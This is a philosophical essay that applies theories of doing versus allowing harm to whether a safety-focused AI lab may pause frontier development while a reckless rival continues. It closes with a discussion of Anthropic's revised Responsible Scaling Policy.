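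The essay proposes a test that ignores ownership. You let something happen only if it would also have happened had you made no decision. A mother who doesn't feed her baby lets it die, however wrong that is, because it would also have starved had she been unconscious. Someone who removes a working barrier causes the death, whoever owns the barrier. Suppose you are in a shelter during a blizzard, kept warm by a fire that you have to keep feeding. If you stop feeding it, you let yourself die, but if you walk out into the snow, you cause your own death, even though you supplied the protection you are leaving and it still needed your work. The essay argues that McMahan's rule would wrongly class both as letting yourself die. It concludes that withdrawing aid can cause a death and still be permissible, and that we should give up the claim that killing is harder to justify than letting die.

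Woollard accepts that her classification depends on moral facts and thinks it should. On her view, doing harm means intruding on someone, and we can't tell whether one person has intruded on another without knowing what belongs to whom. She cites a case of McMahan's in which a man seizes your wallet to pay for an operation that will save him from disfigurement, and you chase him and take it back. You allow his disfigurement, and it seems to matter that the wallet was yours.

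This defence is reasonable, because knowing who owns a barrier does not settle whether they may remove it. But the objection still has some force for the careful lab. Two people could agree about everything the lab did and everything that followed, yet disagree about whether it did harm because they disagree about whether the public had a claim on its work. They cannot use the doctrine to settle that question, since they have to answer it before they can apply the doctrine. Woollard herself says that disputes about classification often depend on whom an object belongs to.

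McMahan was less confident about the distinction than his rule might suggest. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, he wrote that understanding it more clearly might make the intuitions behind it seem less well grounded than we would like. In a passage from the article quoted in *doing and allowing*, an online collection of quotations, he found it hard to believe that the way someone brings about an outcome could matter more than the outcome itself. He asked whether the way a person acts on one occasion could really matter more than all the good in a human life.

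### The man who saves his net

Suppose a man takes his own net from under someone who needs it, simply because he does not want the fire to damage its expensive frame. Woollard gives this example in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* and says that many people would call it murder. She notes that Kai Draper says the same of a very similar case. Yet on Woollard's account the man merely allows the death. Refusing to bring the net in the first place would not seem to be murder.

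Removing the net seems worse than refusing to bring it, even though the man could have the same poor reason for both. Saying that allowing a death for the sake of a net frame is as bad as killing does not explain this difference. Woollard explains it by giving separate moral weight to whether a person acts or fails to act. She suggests that a duty to act makes demands on a person's body, while a duty to leave something in place only makes demands on his possessions, over which he has less authority. Failing to help may therefore be permissible in cases where withdrawing help is not.

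This mostly favours the careful lab, because pausing would largely mean not doing things, and a duty to continue would demand years of work from the people who run the lab. It would count against a lab that shut down a cheap monitoring service already running. If the lab did so to save a little money, knowing that the rival would cause a catastrophe without the service, its position would be much like that of the man with the net, and owning the service would be a poor defence.

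The careful lab has a better reason to stop, because its own models might kill people. As with the leaking furnace, whether it should stop depends on the odds, and the lab can't work those out from the fact that it supplied the protection.

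## The view that removing protection is a category of its own

Quinn, McMahan and Woollard draw the line between doing and allowing harm in different places, but each classifies every removal of protection as one or the other. Matthew Hanser, Timothy Hall, and Christian Barry with Gerhard Øverland think this is a mistake, because removing a barrier differs from both ordinary killing and merely standing by. They disagree about where this third category begins and how much justification conduct in it requires.

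### Preventing people from being saved

A car with one person inside is heading for a cliff, but an obstacle in its path will stop it. You could use the obstacle to stop a second car instead, which has two people inside. Barry and Øverland use this case in *Are trade subsidies and tariffs killing the global poor?* to illustrate a point they credit to Hanser and Rickless. It seems permissible to take the obstacle, although it would be wrong to start a process that kills one person in order to save two.

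Hanser would say that you prevent the first driver from being saved, which he distinguishes from both killing him and letting him die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still thinks that preventing someone from being saved is morally equivalent to merely allowing harm, other things being equal. His view is close to Rickless's, but his reasoning is different. He thinks that someone who prevents a rescue infringes one of the victim's negative rights, just as a killer does. If he is right, Foot cannot use the weakness of positive rights to explain why letting die is easier to justify than killing, because this negative right is no harder to override than a positive one. A critic of the careful lab could therefore prove that the public has a negative right against the removal of a restraint without showing that removing it is worse than allowing harm.

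Hanser's category, preventing people from being saved, covers only rescues that would have gone ahead if the agent had not interfered. A lab that stops training models lets people die, because it stops carrying out a rescue itself rather than interfering with one. If it also deletes a service that would have gone on screening the rival's models, it prevents people from being saved. For Hanser, this is no worse than letting them die as long as the lab owned the service. Hanser makes an exception for resources that do not belong to the agent, so deleting a service that a regulator owned would be harder to justify.

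These verdicts are close to McMahan's. Hanser and McMahan might disagree about the patented technique that the lab licensed to its rival and then withdrew. Read literally, McMahan's rule implies that the lab does harm, but Hanser could say that cancelling the licence is no worse than allowing harm, because the technique still belonged to the lab.

### Denying resources

Hall (2008), in *Doing Harm, Allowing Harm, and Denying Resources*, calls his third category denials of resources. He thinks it is morally distinct, even if each denial also counts as doing or allowing harm, because whether a denial is permissible depends on different facts. For example, you may not push a boulder at someone no matter who owns the boulder, but whether you may drive away a car that is shielding someone from a boulder depends heavily on who owns the car.

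According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Hall also argues that earlier accounts never showed that denying someone a resource has anything important in common with failing to act. Hall further argues that the rule against doing harm, and the permission to allow it, come from rights that people have over themselves before any government exists. In Hall's view, the rules about denying resources don't come from those rights, because a political society can decide how to distribute resources among its members.

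This last argument bears most directly on AI labs. If the careful lab's own model kills people, the lab violates a right they had regardless of the law. But who is entitled to the lab's computers after a pause is partly a political question. A legislature could require any developer leaving the frontier to hand its safety tools to a public testing body. A lab that wiped them instead would be denying the public something the public had a right to. A law could not turn the resignation of the lab's researchers into a denial of resources in the same way, because they have personal rights over their own labour.

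Unless people have some such right, a lab that stops training models doesn't deny them anything they are entitled to, and Hall's view would treat the pause as an ordinary case of allowing harm. His view gives less guidance about people abroad, because the rival's victims could live anywhere, and no legislature represents them all or could decide what share of one company's computers they are owed.

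### Enabling as a middle category

Barry and Øverland keep the word "enabling" but make it a category separate from allowing. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, sets out their two tests. Someone meets the first, relevant action, if an explanation of how she was relevant to a harm refers to something she did. She meets the second, a complete causal process, if an intact sequence runs from her action to the harm. Someone who meets both tests does harm, someone who meets neither allows it, and someone who meets only the first enables it.

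If someone kicks a rock out of a rolling cart's path and the cart hits a man at the bottom of the hill, she enables his injury. She has acted, but no force runs from her kick through the cart to the man. If the cart was standing still with the rock wedged under its wheel, Barry and Øverland say she does harm, because removing the rock releases energy stored in the cart. The same reasoning would explain why someone who fires a gun does harm, even if the trigger only releases a spring.

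The reckless rival could resemble either cart, depending on whether it is already cutting every safeguard it can or would not move while the careful lab was there. But unlike a cart, a company has to decide to move. Barry and Øverland discuss a closer case, in which a rich country subsidises its own farmers, farmers in a poor country can no longer compete, and people there die of poverty. They find no complete causal process between the subsidy and the deaths, so they say that the rich country enables the deaths. A lab whose withdrawal affects people only through markets and a rival's decisions would probably also count as enabling harm, if it meets the test of relevant action.

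Barry and Øverland think enabling is worse than allowing because an enabler "gives rise to cost", meaning that someone suffers harm because of the enabler's location, movements or agency. According to *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (Barry 2019), the victim can complain that she would be doing fine if the enabler were not around. She cannot say this to a bystander. People who do harm also give rise to cost, and they have more control over whether they do. On their view, people must therefore sacrifice the most to avoid doing harm, less to avoid enabling it, and least to avoid allowing it.

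Barry and Øverland illustrate the difference between doing and enabling harm with a case in which poverty will kill 10,000 people in one country and 1,000 in another. A subsidy would prevent all the deaths in the first country but double those in the second. They think it plausible that we should grant the subsidy, though few people would accept killing 1,000 to save 10,000. A careful lab that feared doing great harm with its own models could use the same reasoning to defend a pause that enabled a smaller harm.

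Some ways of enabling harm are harder to justify than others. Selling arms to a dictator who uses them to terrorise his people also counts as enabling, and Barry calls it particularly problematic to contribute to harm by giving others the means to do it. A lab that sold its chips to the rival when it left would be contributing in this way, but a lab that simply left would not.

### Whether stopping is a relevant action

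Barry and Øverland took the idea of relevant action from Judith Jarvis Thomson, who suggested that there is always an answer to how a person did harm but none to how she allowed it. Woollard thinks this is false. When she is late to collect her children and her husband asks how it happened, she might answer that she was struggling with a broken-down car or playing with a puppy. Barry and Øverland avoid this problem by asking instead how the person was relevant to the harm. The answer is then that she did not collect the children, and playing with the puppy is no part of it.

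On their version of the question, a pause by itself involves no relevant action. The board's vote and the meetings with staff explain how the lab came to stop, much as the puppy explains why Woollard was late. The lab was relevant to the catastrophe because it did not train the models that would have restrained the rival, so it allowed the catastrophe but did not enable it. Deleting a screening service would be a relevant action, and the lab would then have enabled whatever harm the service would have stopped.

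Woollard thinks this leaves open how to pick out the relevant fact about someone's behaviour and what makes it a fact about something she did. Different answers could classify some cases differently. The lab's pause may be one of these cases, because "it shut down its frontier programme" and "it trained no more models" describe it equally accurately, but only the first sounds like an action.

Barry's reply to Woollard suggests another way to tell allowing harm from enabling it. If someone enables harm, the victims would have been better off had that person been absent, which is not true if the person merely allows it. If everyone at the careful lab had vanished on the day of the pause, the lab would have released no new models and the rival would still have escaped its restraint, so the lab allows that harm. But the screening service would have kept running for a while, so the lab enables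 harm by deleting it.

The answers change if we imagine instead that the lab had never existed. There would then have been no screening service to delete, and the public would have been no better off. But if officials left the rival unregulated because they were counting on the careful lab, even a quiet pause would look like enabling.

Going back so far is probably a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an example of Shelly Kagan's in which a prince squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, the new king, for food. The king refuses, and the prince starves. If the king had never existed, the prince would have had the throne and plenty to eat, yet the king clearly only allows him to die. Barry also needs the narrower comparison for his verdicts. He says that Bob enables Victor's death by driving his own car out of the boulder's path, but if Bob had never existed, his car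 would not have been there to protect Victor.

### Whether ownership changes the category

Woollard also doubts that energy is the right thing to look for. Barry and Øverland do not explain what transferring energy and releasing it have in common, or whether anything else could complete a causal process. A registrar marries a couple by pronouncing them married, and a legislature changes what people may do by passing a law. We naturally treat these acts as parts of an intact sequence, though energy has little to do with it. Nearly all of the careful lab's influence on its rival would work in ways like these, so the physical examples are of limited help.

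Her main objection is that Bob does harm if he drives away Victor's car but allows harm if he drives away his own, so removing a barrier cannot always be enabling. Barry replies that Bob enables harm in both cases, and that taking Victor's car is worse because it violates Victor's property rights and because Bob would give up more by leaving his own car in place. This moral difference does not require two categories. Someone who refuses to save a stranger when it would take almost no sacrifice behaves much worse than someone who refuses when it would mean losing both legs, but both allow harm.

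Barry adds that the point of the distinction is to sort cases before we judge them morally. Everyone already agrees that infringing property rights matters, so it would be odd to build those rights into the sorting. Leaving them out answers the complaint that McMahan's and Woollard's classifications already contain a moral judgement. People who disagreed about the public's claim on the lab's screening service could still agree that the lab had enabled harm by deleting it. They would have to settle that claim, though, before they knew how strong a justification the deletion needed.

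Barry, Hanser, Hall and Woollard all treat ownership as important in judging someone who removes protection, so the choice between their classifications will often matter little. It matters more when someone removes a barrier to protect himself. Barry and Øverland say you clearly may not take a rock to shield your own limb from one runaway cart if this clears the way for another cart to kill someone, but Woollard does not find this clear. If Barry and Øverland are right, the careful lab would need a much better reason than its own finances to dismantle a safeguard that was already working.

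### How people classify these cases

In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland tested whether the middle category matches how people judge. They ran three studies, recruiting 240 people in the United States for each through the online platform Mechanical Turk. Each person read one of eight short stories, so 30 people judged each story in each study.

In every story, a cart injures Tom at the bottom of a hill. In Push, John pushes the cart. In Stayback, he fails to put a rock in its way. In Remove, he takes away a rock that would have stopped it, and in Interpose, he puts down a rock that stops Tom from getting out of the cart's path. In the culpable versions, John knows that Tom will be injured and could avoid this without great sacrifice. In the innocent versions, he does not know and nobody could expect him to.

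In the first study, people chose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm", and the second added "enabling harm" as an option. In the third, people rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

| Story | Version | First study: chose "allowing" | Second study: chose "enabling" | Third study: average agreement that John should compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Culpable | 17% | 13% | 6.17 |
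| Push | Innocent | 43% | 53% | 4.87 |
| Stayback | Culpable | 90% | 20% | 4.27 |
| Stayback | Innocent | 93% | 17% | 2.63 |
| Interpose | Culpable | 40% | 53% | 6.00 |
| Interpose | Innocent | 60% | 77% | 2.60 |
| Remove | Culpable | 37% | 37% | 5.87 |
| Remove | Innocent | 80% | 63% | 2.50 |

When people had only two labels to choose from, their answers about Remove and Interpose fell between their answers about Push and Stayback. When "enabling" was added as a third label, it was the most common choice for both, though only narrowly for the culpable version of Remove, where eleven people chose it, ten chose "doing" and nine chose "allowing". In the third study, people treated a John who removed or interposed a rock much like one who had pushed the cart if he was culpable, and much like one who had stood by if he was innocent.

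The results are good evidence that people other than philosophers also find removals hard to classify, but weaker evidence that they recognise a third category defined by relevant action and causal processes. More than half of those who read the innocent version of Push called it enabling, although it is meant to be the clearest possible case of doing harm. Barry and Øverland hold that judgements about such clear cases do not depend on what the agent knew, but in these studies they did. Some people may have used "enabling" to mean that John was involved but not to blame, or chosen the middle label because they were unsure.

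The careful lab's leaders are unlike John in either version. They foresee that the rival may cause a catastrophe, so they are not innocent as he is in one version. But if they carried on, their own models might kill people, so they are not culpable as he is in the other. The stories also leave out who owns the rock and have no rival who makes a free choice, and whether someone owes compensation after an injury is a different question from what they may do beforehand. Barry and colleagues leave open whether people treat enabling as distinct in other respects.

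Even if everyone agreed about these cases, that would not prove the distinction should matter. Barry accepts that intuitive judgements can conflict and that we have to test them against each other and against more general principles.

### Self-defence

Lippert-Rasmussen argues that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it, partly by appealing to cases of self-defence. Suppose, for example, that a boulder is rolling towards you, but a rock in its path will stop it. A man is about to take the rock for his garden, and you can prevent him only by breaking his arm. In another version, nothing is in the boulder's path, and the man could put a rock there but won't unless you break his arm. Breaking his arm is easier to defend in the first version. A natural explanation is that he needs a stronger reason to remove your protection than to refuse to provide it.

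Barry makes a similar comparison between doing and allowing. You may kill a negligent motorist if that is the only way to stop his car from permanently disfiguring you, but you may not kill a bystander who negligently failed to warn you about the car, even if you needed the warning to survive.

If the careful lab were about to delete a working screening service, a court could order it not to, and officials could seize the servers, without making the lab's staff keep working. To prevent a pause, officials would have to make people build frontier models, which is more like forcing the man to fetch a rock. This would also force the lab to endanger everyone its models might kill, so officials would need more than an appeal to self-defence to justify it.

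### Planning on the lab's presence

Lippert-Rasmussen's other argument concerns people who act on a reasonable belief that an obstacle to harm will stay in place, or that someone will put one there. Suppose campers pitch their tent below a wall that stops falling rocks, reasonably expecting the wall to stay. Someone who takes it down exposes them to a danger they would have avoided if there had never been a wall, because they would have camped elsewhere.

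A defender of Rickless could accept this and still hold that enabling and allowing are morally equivalent. The Equivalence Hypothesis applies only when other things are equal, and the campers' reliance makes them unequal. Reliance also seems to count against someone who led the campers to expect a wall and then never built it, though he merely allows harm. Separately, Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that some of the cases used to support the equivalence are too similar to diverting a runaway trolley to tell us much, and that others depend on the elusive idea of a "completely stable" situation. It would be hard to say whether the public's situation was stable while the rival kept its safeguards only because of the careful lab.

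Whichever side is right about the equivalence, a pause can be harder to justify when others have relied on the careful lab. A government might have put off a law on frontier models, or chosen not to hire its own examiners, because it expected the lab to keep setting the standard. Another developer might have closed its own monitoring team and used the lab's findings about the rival instead. When the lab pauses, both lack protection that they would have arranged for themselves if they had known it would stop.

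The officials' complaint is only as strong as their reasons for expecting the lab to stay. If the lab had published the conditions under which it would stop, officials who ignored those conditions could hardly claim to have been misled. They would have a much better complaint if the lab had asked them not to regulate because its own presence was restraining the rival. A lab that defends its work this way makes it harder to justify leaving, because the more it persuades officials that it is holding back reckless rivals, the more reasonable it is for them to depend on it.

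The campers acted on their own belief about the wall, but most of the people the rival might kill have made no plans around the careful lab. Officials in some countries made such plans for their citizens, which may be enough to give those citizens a claim. People in other countries would lose just as much but could not base a claim on reliance. The other developer's claim is weaker too, at least if it relied on a competitor only to save money, though the users of its products may still need the monitoring.

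The lab owes those who relied on it enough time to replace it. A regulator might be able to hire examiners within months, while a legislature might need a year or more to pass the law it had postponed. If the lab thinks its next model could kill people, it should not have to keep training more capable models in the meantime, but it might still be able to examine the rival's models with its existing tools. Once officials have had a fair chance to replace the lab, they can no longer reasonably count on it to stay.

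## The view that only the outcomes matter

A consequentialist could agree that the careful lab should give officials notice before it pauses, but only because pausing abruptly would put people in more danger. On this view, the lab should do whatever minimizes the combined risk from its own models and the rival's. It makes no difference whether the lab does, enables or allows the harm that remains. Anthropic's claim that a lone pause could leave the world less safe is also about outcomes, though a company can believe it without believing that only outcomes matter.

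On this view, the lab should continue if doing so would greatly restrain the rival and its own models are fairly safe, and pause if its own models are the greater danger. It should not choose the more dangerous course on the grounds that somebody else would then cause the harm.

The view also avoids disputes about classification. If the lab cancelled the rival's free licence to a safety technique, the public would be in the same danger no matter which of McMahan, Woollard and Hanser classified the cancellation correctly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Bennett and Shelly Kagan argued that no account of doing and allowing could both match our intuitions and show why the difference matters.

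### Rachels's bathtub cases

James Rachels gave a simpler argument in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy unconscious in the water and leaves him to drown. Rachels thinks that Smith behaves no worse than Jones. Because the cases are otherwise alike, he concludes that killing is not in itself worse than letting die, and that if most killings are worse, something else about them must explain it.

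Most people struggle to see a moral difference between the two men, but Frances Kamm thinks there is one. Suppose we could bring the boy back to life, but only by killing the man responsible. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. If she is right, a lab whose own model had caused a disaster might have to sacrifice more to repair the damage than a lab that had paused and let a rival cause one.

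Scott Hill denies that the cases are otherwise alike, because Jones could have either killed his cousin or let him die, while Smith could not have merely let his cousin die. Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin drowning and kills him rather than letting him drown. This seems worse than what either Smith or Jones did, and Hill thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. Kagan, though a critic of the doctrine, also rejects Rachels's inference. A factor can matter in some settings and not in others, so one pair of cases cannot show that it never matters.

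The pair also seems to test the wrong thing. Liu (2012) notes in *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* that Rachels seems to be asking how reprehensible each man is, whereas the doctrine is usually a claim about how much good an act must achieve to be permissible. Smith and Jones achieve no good, so comparing them can't show whether a good reason would have excused Jones more easily than Smith. The careful lab does have a good reason to stop, and its leaders need to know whether that reason is enough to justify stopping.

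### Bennett's test

Bennett defines the distinction and then argues that, so defined, it could not matter in itself. He calls a person's conduct positively relevant to a harm if most of the other ways she could have behaved at the time would have avoided it, and negatively relevant if most of them would have led to it. Pouring salt on a slug is positively relevant to its death, because almost anything else the person might have done would have left it alive. Failing to move a slug out of the path of a car is negatively relevant, because the car would have crushed it whether the person sat down, whistled or went home.

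If the careful lab stopped frontier work, it could sell accounting software, study older models or close altogether, and none of these would restrain the rival. Only a narrow range of conduct would, such as continuing to release models that are both capable and safe. The lab's pause is therefore negatively relevant to the rival's catastrophe and counts as allowing it. If the lab's own model killed people, the lab's conduct would be positively relevant to the deaths, because most of the things it could have done would not have involved releasing that model.

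The result is less clear for a company than for a person beside a road, because it depends on the period we consider. Suppose a training run is under way, and the finished model would restrain the rival. Most of what the staff could do this morning would leave the run going, so halting it looks positively relevant to the catastrophe. Over the next year, though, most of what the company could do would not produce a frontier model, so stopping looks negatively relevant.

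Bennett would not think this matters much. If someone dies because of how you behaved, it hardly seems to matter whether many or few of your other options would also have led to the death. He thinks we are misled because harms are usually easy to avoid when most conduct would avoid them, and hard to avoid when most conduct would lead to them. When two harms are equally hard to avoid and everything else is equal, he sees no moral difference between doing one and allowing the other. The careful lab could still defend itself by saying that restraining the rival is difficult, since it takes years of expensive and dangerous work. But it could not claim that it had nothing to do with the catastrophe. Bennett calls it a muddle to confuse that claim with "I could have prevented it, but I did not".

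Quinn objects that Bennett's test gives the wrong answer in two cases. In the first, if Henry stays completely still, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Any movement would prevent this, so the test counts Henry's stillness as positively relevant, although he seems only to let Bill die. In the second, any movement by Henry will trigger a motion detector and kill Bill. If Henry waves his arm, the test counts him as negatively relevant, although he plainly kills Bill. Quinn thinks Henry may stay still in the first case if that is necessary to save five people, but may not move in the second to save five.

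The case of the assassin Sassan is a bigger problem for the test when we apply it to AI labs. A second assassin was ready to shoot, so most of what Sassan could have done would have led to the same death, and the test makes him negatively relevant to it. By the same reasoning, if a lab's model killed people when a rival was about to release an equally deadly one, the lab would be only negatively relevant to the deaths, and the test would count it as allowing harm rather than doing it.

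Bennett replied that Sassan was positively relevant to his victim's dying by a particular time. Howard-Snyder answered by changing the story so that the second assassin would have killed the victim at the same moment. Bennett's reply works better for labs, because two companies are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the same day. Still, whether a lab has killed people should not depend on whether its rival would have killed them at the same moment or later.

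Bennett accepts that his test may not exactly match ordinary talk of killing and letting die. But the less it matches, the less he can infer from it about the ordinary distinction. Even if the number of alternatives is morally trivial, some other difference between Sassan and a bystander might matter morally.

### Having a say, and being responsible

Quinn thinks that a person's body is his own only if his say over it can outweigh the greater needs of others. If killing were as easy to justify as letting die, only the balance of losses and gains would protect a man trapped on the road, and his refusal would add nothing. Having a say also means that he can give up his protection, because he would have no real say if harming him were just as wrong when he had agreed to it.

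If Quinn is right, it isn't enough for the careful lab to minimise the risk it imposes on people. It also has to consider what they are willing to accept from it.

Samuel Scheffler (2004) defends the distinction between doing and allowing without saying exactly where it lies. He argues that anyone who tries to meet a moral requirement is already regulating her own conduct, which is something she does rather than merely allows. She must therefore accept a special responsibility for what she does. A morality that told people only to produce the best outcome at every opportunity would treat their agency as a mere instrument. But we blame people who fail to meet moral requirements, and whether they deserve blame does not depend on whether blaming them would have good effects. Scheffler concludes that a morality for responsible agents has to include some distinction like this one.

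Scheffler's argument gives the careful lab a reason to treat the risk from its own training runs differently from other risks, because it is answerable for its own runs in a way that it is not for the rival's. But the argument doesn't settle how much more weight the lab should give to the harms it causes, or whether ending a restraint counts as something it does.

Liu tries to fit the doctrine into consequentialism by counting more evils in the outcome. When someone lets a person die, the victim loses his life and his authority over it. When someone kills him, the killer also unjustly interferes with that authority, which is a third evil. This may explain why killing needs more justification than allowing a natural death, but it explains less when a lab would be allowing another company to kill. If the careful lab's model would unjustly interfere with its victims' authority over their lives,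 the rival's presumably would too. A consequentialist would have to count the interference in both cases, which gives the lab no reason to prefer that the rival commit it.

### When the same people are at risk from either lab

Kamm imagines a trolley heading towards five people, with five others on a side track. She thinks a bystander must not turn it, although the same number would die either way. Her judgement is hard to explain if doing harm is no worse than allowing it. But turning the trolley would kill different people from those it already threatens. Suppose instead that both tracks lead to the same five people, and the side track runs uphill, so the trolley might stop before it reaches them. The bystander should surely turn it, even though, if it still killed them, he would have sent it down that track.

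The careful lab could be in a similar position. If either company's model might kill everyone, then both companies put the same people at risk. Any course that lowers the total risk lowers it for each person, and nobody is sacrificed to save someone else. Each person therefore seems to have reason to prefer the lower total, whichever company creates the remaining risk. This is an inference from the philosophers' arguments, which mostly concern choices between different victims.

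Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in 2025, raises an objection that supports this view. The objection is to the doctrine that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. In his example, Maria can save her own life only by running over Wilfred. The doctrine requires her to die instead, but if Wilfred had only needed rescuing, it would have let her leave him and save herself. Wilfred doesn't care whether he dies by being run over or by being left to die, so Carlsmith asks for whose sake Maria has to die.

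One reply is that Wilfred has reason to care about being wronged. Carlsmith thinks this is circular, because the distinction between killing him and leaving him must already matter for only the killing to wrong him in that way. Others say that Wilfred simply has a stronger claim against being killed, but Carlsmith doubts that such a claim could bind anyone if it served nothing that anyone had reason to care about. He accepts that there can be good practical reasons for rules against killing, such as the benefits of living among people who follow them.

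Quinn has a better reply than either of these. Wilfred may not care which of two deaths he suffers, but while he is alive he has reason to care whether other people are allowed to run him over whenever they have more to gain. This concern about being at the disposal of others is much weaker when the risk he faces is necessary to reduce a larger risk to himself.

Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, explores a principle that might also support the careful lab. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill had argued that the doctrine that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it absurdly requires us to do as little as possible, because almost anything we do may cause unforeseeable harm far in the future. Unruh considers the answer that the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it when our conduct, judged in advance,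 raises nobody's risk. The careful lab might meet this condition if its work lowers everyone's risk. But the work lowers their risk only compared with a pause that frees the rival. Compared with neither company doing frontier work, it raises everyone's risk, and the lab can foresee the danger.

### Where some people would lose

Kamm also describes a town considering buying an ambulance that will not stop for a pedestrian if more than one patient on board would die as a result. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance would make each person safer. It still seems wrong to use it, because on some particular day it will run over one person to save others.

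A catastrophe that killed everyone would be different, since no one would survive to benefit. Smaller catastrophes could be much more like the ambulance case. If the careful lab's model caused a disaster in one region, people there would die from work that had made the rest of the world safer. The argument from shared risk is therefore stronger for human extinction than for a catastrophe that kills a million people.

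A threat to everyone may still put some people at more risk than others. Suppose the careful lab's next model could cause a catastrophe within a year, while the rival would need another decade to build anything as dangerous. A ninety-year-old woman might be safer if the lab paused, even if continuing would lower the total risk to everyone now alive. If the lab continues, it exposes her to danger for other people's benefit, and Quinn's argument fully applies to her.

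Whether everyone gains can also depend on how we describe people. *Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that a person's prospects under a policy can change with the description we use. Each of us, identified by name, might be safer if the careful lab continued. But the person described as "the first person the careful lab's next model would kill" is worse off if the lab continues, though nobody knows who that is.

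Contractualists, who think an act is permissible only if it can be justified to each person it affects, have a related dispute about whether people's objections should rest on their prospects beforehand or on what eventually happens to them. Both answers have problems, as Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. The careful lab could tell everyone beforehand that its work made them safer. If its model then killed some of them, their complaint would be that it had killed them, and the lab might not be able to answer that by pointing to the odds they had faced earlier.

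### What people have agreed to

A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient to lower his risk of dying, even though she will have killed him if the operation goes wrong. She may not operate if he is awake and refuses, even if his refusal is foolish. She doesn't sacrifice him for anyone else in either case, but in the second she overrides his say over his own body. This part of Quinn's rationale still applies when both labs put the same people at risk. The careful lab has not asked the public to accept the danger from its models, and some people would refuse.

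The rival's failure to ask the people at risk for their consent does not entitle the lab to proceed without it, just as a patient's never having agreed to his illness does not entitle a surgeon to operate. The lab could better reply that a patient who refuses surgery decides only for himself, whereas anyone who vetoed the careful lab's work would leave everyone else exposed to the rival. Neither pausing nor continuing could win everyone's consent, so the closest substitute is probably a decision by governments that answer to the people at risk. The lab's own belief that it is lowering the total risk is a much poorer substitute.

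Carlsmith considers both the outcomes of AI companies' work and who may impose its risks. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025), he argues that the only possible justification for trying to build superintelligence is the chance that others would build it regardless. But he thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person, and he supports restraints that would stop all companies from doing so. When he discusses working for a company that does more harm than good, he separates whether working there would have good effects from whether it is morally permissible.

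He adds that people can easily misuse the argument that someone else will build it, for instance when they mainly want to take part. The careful lab's leaders might make that mistake without noticing, because the forecast that supports continuing also protects their business. A consequentialist can take this seriously without accepting the doctrine. If companies tend to exaggerate how much good their presence does, a rule against imposing such risks without public approval might lead to less harm than letting each company act on its own estimate.

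## Whether a safety-focused lab holds reckless rivals back

So far, we have assumed that the careful lab restrains its rival. If a real lab restrains no one, its pause removes no barrier, so there is no removal for Rickless, McMahan or anyone else to classify. If the lab has been making its rivals faster or less careful, pausing could even protect people.

Anthropic is a good test case for the claim because it once promised to pause under certain conditions and has since explained why it withdrew the promise.

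### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If those safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would have to pause.

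Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now separates the precautions it will take whatever other companies do from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least protected companies "would set the pace" and the more careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. It kept both statements in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

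The claim that a safety-focused lab slows its rivals is an ambiguous forecast. Pausing would not directly speed the rivals up, and if the lab was in the lead, the frontier may advance more slowly without it. It is more plausible that rivals would use weaker safeguards after a pause, because nobody would be showing customers and officials that a leading model can have better ones.

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). It also still promises to delay in some situations, depending on its competitors. If it is about to develop a highly capable model (roughly, one that could replace its own researchers) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. But it will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has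 a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic must also publish some of its reasoning about rivals. If it concludes that AI companies together are imposing a high risk, but goes ahead partly because other companies' models would be dangerous anyway, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what good it does by continuing. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, both its board and a separate trust that helps govern the company must approve the report. These rules do not require Anthropic to show that its rivals would behave worse without it.

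### Whether it should have kept the promise

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing towards an imminent global catastrophe. Under the second version, Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. That version started from strict safeguards that Anthropic could relax if rivals did not match them, whereas the current one starts from looser safeguards that Anthropic will tighten if rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

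Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They agree that a company acting alone faces a real problem, and they would rather it admitted this than left in place a promise it wouldn't honour. But they also think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and might have spurred others to act. They think a published report in which the company admits the risk is too high but defends the release will not have the same effect.

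Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended it in his own name. He thinks it was a mistake to give the impression that Anthropic would pause alone whenever it could not keep risk low. The old rules seemed to require the company to protect its models against state-backed thieves, perhaps within two years, and he saw no way to do that without stopping development for a long time or slowing it almost as much. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic also had a reason to avoid declaring that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one could trigger a pause.

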